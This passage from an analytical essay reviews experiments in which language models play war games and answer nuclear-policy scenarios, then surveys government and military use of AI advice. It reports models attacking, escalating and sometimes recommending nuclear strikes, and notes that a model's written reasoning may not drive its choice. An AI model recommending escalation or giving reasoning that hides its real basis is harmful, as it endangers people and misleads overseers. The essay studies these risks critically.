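The result was clearest in the third version, where the agents knew the number of rounds. In the last round, neither agent has any future peace to protect, so both should attack. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first, an argument game theorists call backward induction. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic game, but all its games ended in war when it knew the number of rounds. Gemini wrote out the whole argument in its private reasoning. The theory predicts war in the first round, but a quarter of these wars began later.

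Wars were more common with three agents, as some political realists would expect of a world with more great powers. Part of the increase comes simply from having more agents that could attack. If each agent attacks half the time, two agents will have a war in 75 per cent of games and three in 87.5 per cent, even if none is more afraid. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49 to 62 per cent.

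Chupilkin credits the fall in wars in the last version to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing makes this unlikely. Nearly all the wars that messages seem to have prevented would have started in the first round, and agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second. The models may have been more patient because they expected to talk later, or the mention of messages may have made the game sound friendlier.

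Chupilkin did not test whether rewording the rules would change the results. Testing a few equivalent wordings would have helped to separate these two explanations, even though, as he argues, nobody can test every possible one.

### The same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested consistency more thoroughly. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the state that the model was advising, and put every question to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

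Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes a model's output partly random. A government could change the setting, or ask the model a hundred times and take the most common answer. Either would make its policy more predictable but not necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, yet it recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

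The models' choices also varied with the state named. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding to the scenario that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible significantly raised the rate for only three of the eight models. Political realists would probably have expected a larger effect.

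These models recommended nuclear use far less readily than those in Payne's study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, used nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 per cent of its games in that study. A long game offers many more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does, and Payne's rules rewarded escalation. A model's behaviour in one test is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

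### Strategy or a familiar role?

The training data of language models includes accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, theories of deterrence, and probably much of the scholarship that these simulations are supposed to test. A model that is told it leads a nuclear power may simply imitate the leaders in those texts. The personified state would then be a role the model had learned from the texts, so its behaviour would not confirm the theory being tested.

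There are signs of this. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and decided with "bravado". Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado". GPT-4o-mini gave the most weight to domestic support, although it has no voters. GPT-4-Base, which only continues text, was the most violent model in its study. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models may have absorbed this emphasis, but did not test the idea.

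Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that the same instructions produced very different behaviour. This is good evidence that the instructions did not fully determine how the models behaved. But the models could still have been playing a part, since two actors can play the same part differently.

Chupilkin's game avoids some of the problem because its basic instructions refer only to agents, never to states. The models can't have been imitating a head of state, but they may still have been repeating game theory. People who play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in laboratories often cooperate until near the end, even when they know the number of rounds. Most of the models attacked at once, which is closer to the textbook prediction than to how people play.

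Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the story and the incentives independently. They could present the same payoffs as a border dispute, a price war between supermarkets and a game between unnamed agents. If a model attacked only in the border dispute, the story would explain its choice. They could also reverse Payne's rule, so that the more extreme action lost territory. A model that was playing strategically would soon show restraint, while one following a Cold War script would keep escalating.

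Exact thresholds would make an even better test. In the earlier example, a state that makes a single demand should switch from the safe demand to the risky one at a probability of 3/7. A model that had only learned that uncertainty causes wars would have no reason to switch there. A model that did switch there might have worked out the answer with a textbook method, but it would still be choosing strategically.

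A model's private reasoning can't settle the matter by itself, because the model might write a plausible argument that doesn't influence its decision. Researchers could check by editing the argument before the model chooses. If they replace a case for attacking with an equally good case for waiting and the model still attacks, the written argument probably didn't cause the decision.

For a state with an AI-run neighbour, it would matter little in a familiar kind of crisis whether the AI was playing a role or reasoning strategically, because a system that always acts like a Cold War leader is as dangerous as one that has calculated that it should. The difference would matter much more in a crisis without historical precedent, where a role gives no guidance but a strategist can still work out what to do.

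### What governments have let AI do

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. It had previously helped people obtain documents from a government website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about public contracts, to keep corrupt officials away from them. The formal decree made Rama responsible for the system. Diella therefore has a minister's title without a minister's independent power, which makes it the opposite of the AI that governs through a president who signs whatever it recommends.

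Military use is less visible and probably more important. In their introduction to a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could contribute to that decision. An automated defence might respond on its own to an attack and so start a war, or a decision-support system might give leaders predictions and recommendations. They call more direct contributions of this kind "imminent and inevitable", but concede that their proposal remains speculative.

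Some of the groundwork for using AI in military decisions exists. American special forces and contractors built a system that used news, weather and satellite images to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, reportedly with 70 per cent accuracy. That figure means little without the system's false-alarm rate. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements with defence companies to supply AI for American national security. Scale AI, which helped to produce the nuclear benchmark, offers a version of Meta's model for planning military operations. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

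Governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use them, and Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said something similar. These promises leave open how much a human decision may depend on a machine's advice. International talks have also concentrated on weapons and only recently begun to consider AI that advises on whether to fight.

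Erskine and Miller point out that more than one machine may give advice. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, some of which cooperate badly, and each could use its own AI. A president might then receive several confident but incompatible estimates of the same threat, as with the army and the treasury in the earlier example.

Contributors to the special issue disagree about how AI advice would affect a state. Vold thinks it could help tired commanders picture and compare their options, while Renic fears that leaders would lose the habit of moral judgement. Hammond-Errey warns that governments could lose some of their independence to the companies that supply the systems. Deeks imagines an encounter between two underwater drones that escalates into a war, partly because one cannot recognise a warning shot.

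Erskine and Davis make the argument most relevant to states as agents, which is that AI could weaken a state's ability to learn from its mistakes. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war could examine what officials had written and ask them why they believed it. If a future government goes to war partly because of a model's estimate, an inquiry may find the estimate but nobody who can explain it. This is a real danger, though the state could reduce it by keeping the model and its inputs. An inquiry could then rerun the model with different evidence, which it can't do with a former minister.

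Governments have so far bought and tested AI advice far more often than they have handed decisions over to AI, and no national government is known to let AI make most of its main decisions. However, outsiders can see contracts and promises more easily than they can see how a cabinet reaches its decisions. Even a record of how often a president followed an AI system's advice would not show whether she depended on it, because her own judgement might lead her to agree with it 99 times in 100. It would be more useful to know whether she could still reach a decision if the system were switched off.
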